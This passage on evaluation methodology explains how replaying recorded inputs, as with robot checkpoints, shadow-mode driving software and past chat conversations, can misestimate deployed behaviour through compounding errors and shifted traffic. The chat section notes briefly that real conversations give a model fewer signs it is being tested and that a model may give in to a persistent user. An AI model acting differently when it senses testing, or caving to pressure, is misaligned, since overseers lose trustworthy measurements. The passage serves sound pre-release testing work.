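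All the policies in this test received inputs from human demonstrations, which is another form of the fixed-prompt design. Inputs recorded during the robot's own attempts would have included the missing situation. A researcher could record the inputs from a few seconds in which one checkpoint leaves the arm at rest, then run another checkpoint on those inputs to see whether its actions would move the arm. Only the first movement matters, so the researcher doesn't need to know what would happen afterwards. Cowling proposes a similar test with the opening frames of the demonstrations but has not yet tried it.

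A small probability of moving the arm at each decision can add up over an attempt. SmolVLA makes about 18 decisions in a 30-second attempt if it executes 30 actions per second. If each decision independently had a 5% chance of moving the arm, the arm would start moving in about 60% of attempts. The replay should therefore estimate the probability at each decision from many draws of the random noise, since a single draw would usually show no movement.

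### Driving software in shadow mode

Developers of driving software can test a new version on public roads in *shadow operation*, where it receives the car's live sensor data and computes what it would do while a person or an older version drives. This differs from a replay only in that the second model runs at the same time as the first.

The result is easiest to interpret when a single output is already a failure. If the new software commands emergency braking on an empty road, that is a false alarm whatever would have happened next. Its developers can count these false alarms per million kilometres and use the rate as a prediction for the released version. If there are none in a million kilometres, and false alarms occur independently, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about three per million kilometres.

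Errors that build up are harder to detect. Suppose the new software would let the car drift to the left by 5 centimetres per second. In shadow operation, the human driver keeps the car in the middle of the lane, so the software always appears to make the same small error. If the software were steering and never corrected the drift, a car with 80 centimetres to spare would leave its lane after 16 seconds. If it corrected the drift as soon as the car was slightly off centre, the error would be harmless. The shadow data can't show which would happen, because the car never drifts as it would with the software steering.

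Counts of disagreements can also be too high. If the new software would have braked half a second before the driver, the car in the recording is still going too fast in the next frame, so the software outputs another brake command. At 30 frames per second, one decision to brake earlier counts as 15 disagreements. The developers should count each episode once and be cautious about what happens after the first disagreement.

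### Replaying past conversations before a release

A company can test a new chat model on conversations that users had with its predecessor. The new model receives each conversation up to one of the old model's replies and writes its own reply instead. Graders then estimate how often the new replies contain an unwanted behaviour. In 2025, OpenAI worked on evaluations built from production conversations. Unlike a fixed set of test questions, such conversations have the length and variety of real use, and they give the new model fewer signs that it is being tested.

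In the notation of the four-cell design, the replay estimates *Y*(B,A), where the readout is now the share of replies with the unwanted behaviour. After release, users will experience *Y*(B,B), and the difference between the two is a trajectory part. This difference can be large even if the replay correctly predicts how often the behaviour occurs in every kind of conversation.

For example, suppose the new model misbehaves in 0.1% of replies in ordinary conversations and in 1% of replies in long programming sessions. If the old traffic is 90% ordinary conversations and 10% programming, the predicted rate is 0.19%. If the new model is better at programming and so attracts more of it, programming might rise to 30% of the traffic. The observed rate would then be 0.37%, almost twice the prediction. With 100,000 replayed replies, the standard error of the prediction is about 0.014 percentage points,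 so sampling error can't explain the gap. The developers can correct for the change in traffic by reporting a separate rate for each kind of conversation and weighting these rates by the new mix once they know it.

Changes within a conversation are harder to correct for. By the tenth turn, the new model is answering a user who has read nine replies from the old one. If the new model would have misunderstood the request at the second turn, or gradually given in to a persistent user, a replay that replaces only the tenth reply will miss this. Users who got a bad answer early on may also have left, so the later recorded turns over-represent conversations that went well with the old model, which may not be the ones that would go well with the new one.

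The recording also contains no results for tool calls that the old model never made. If the new model replies with a search query that the old one never sent, the developers can grade the query itself, but to grade the finished answer they have to run or simulate the search, and from that point on the new model is acting.
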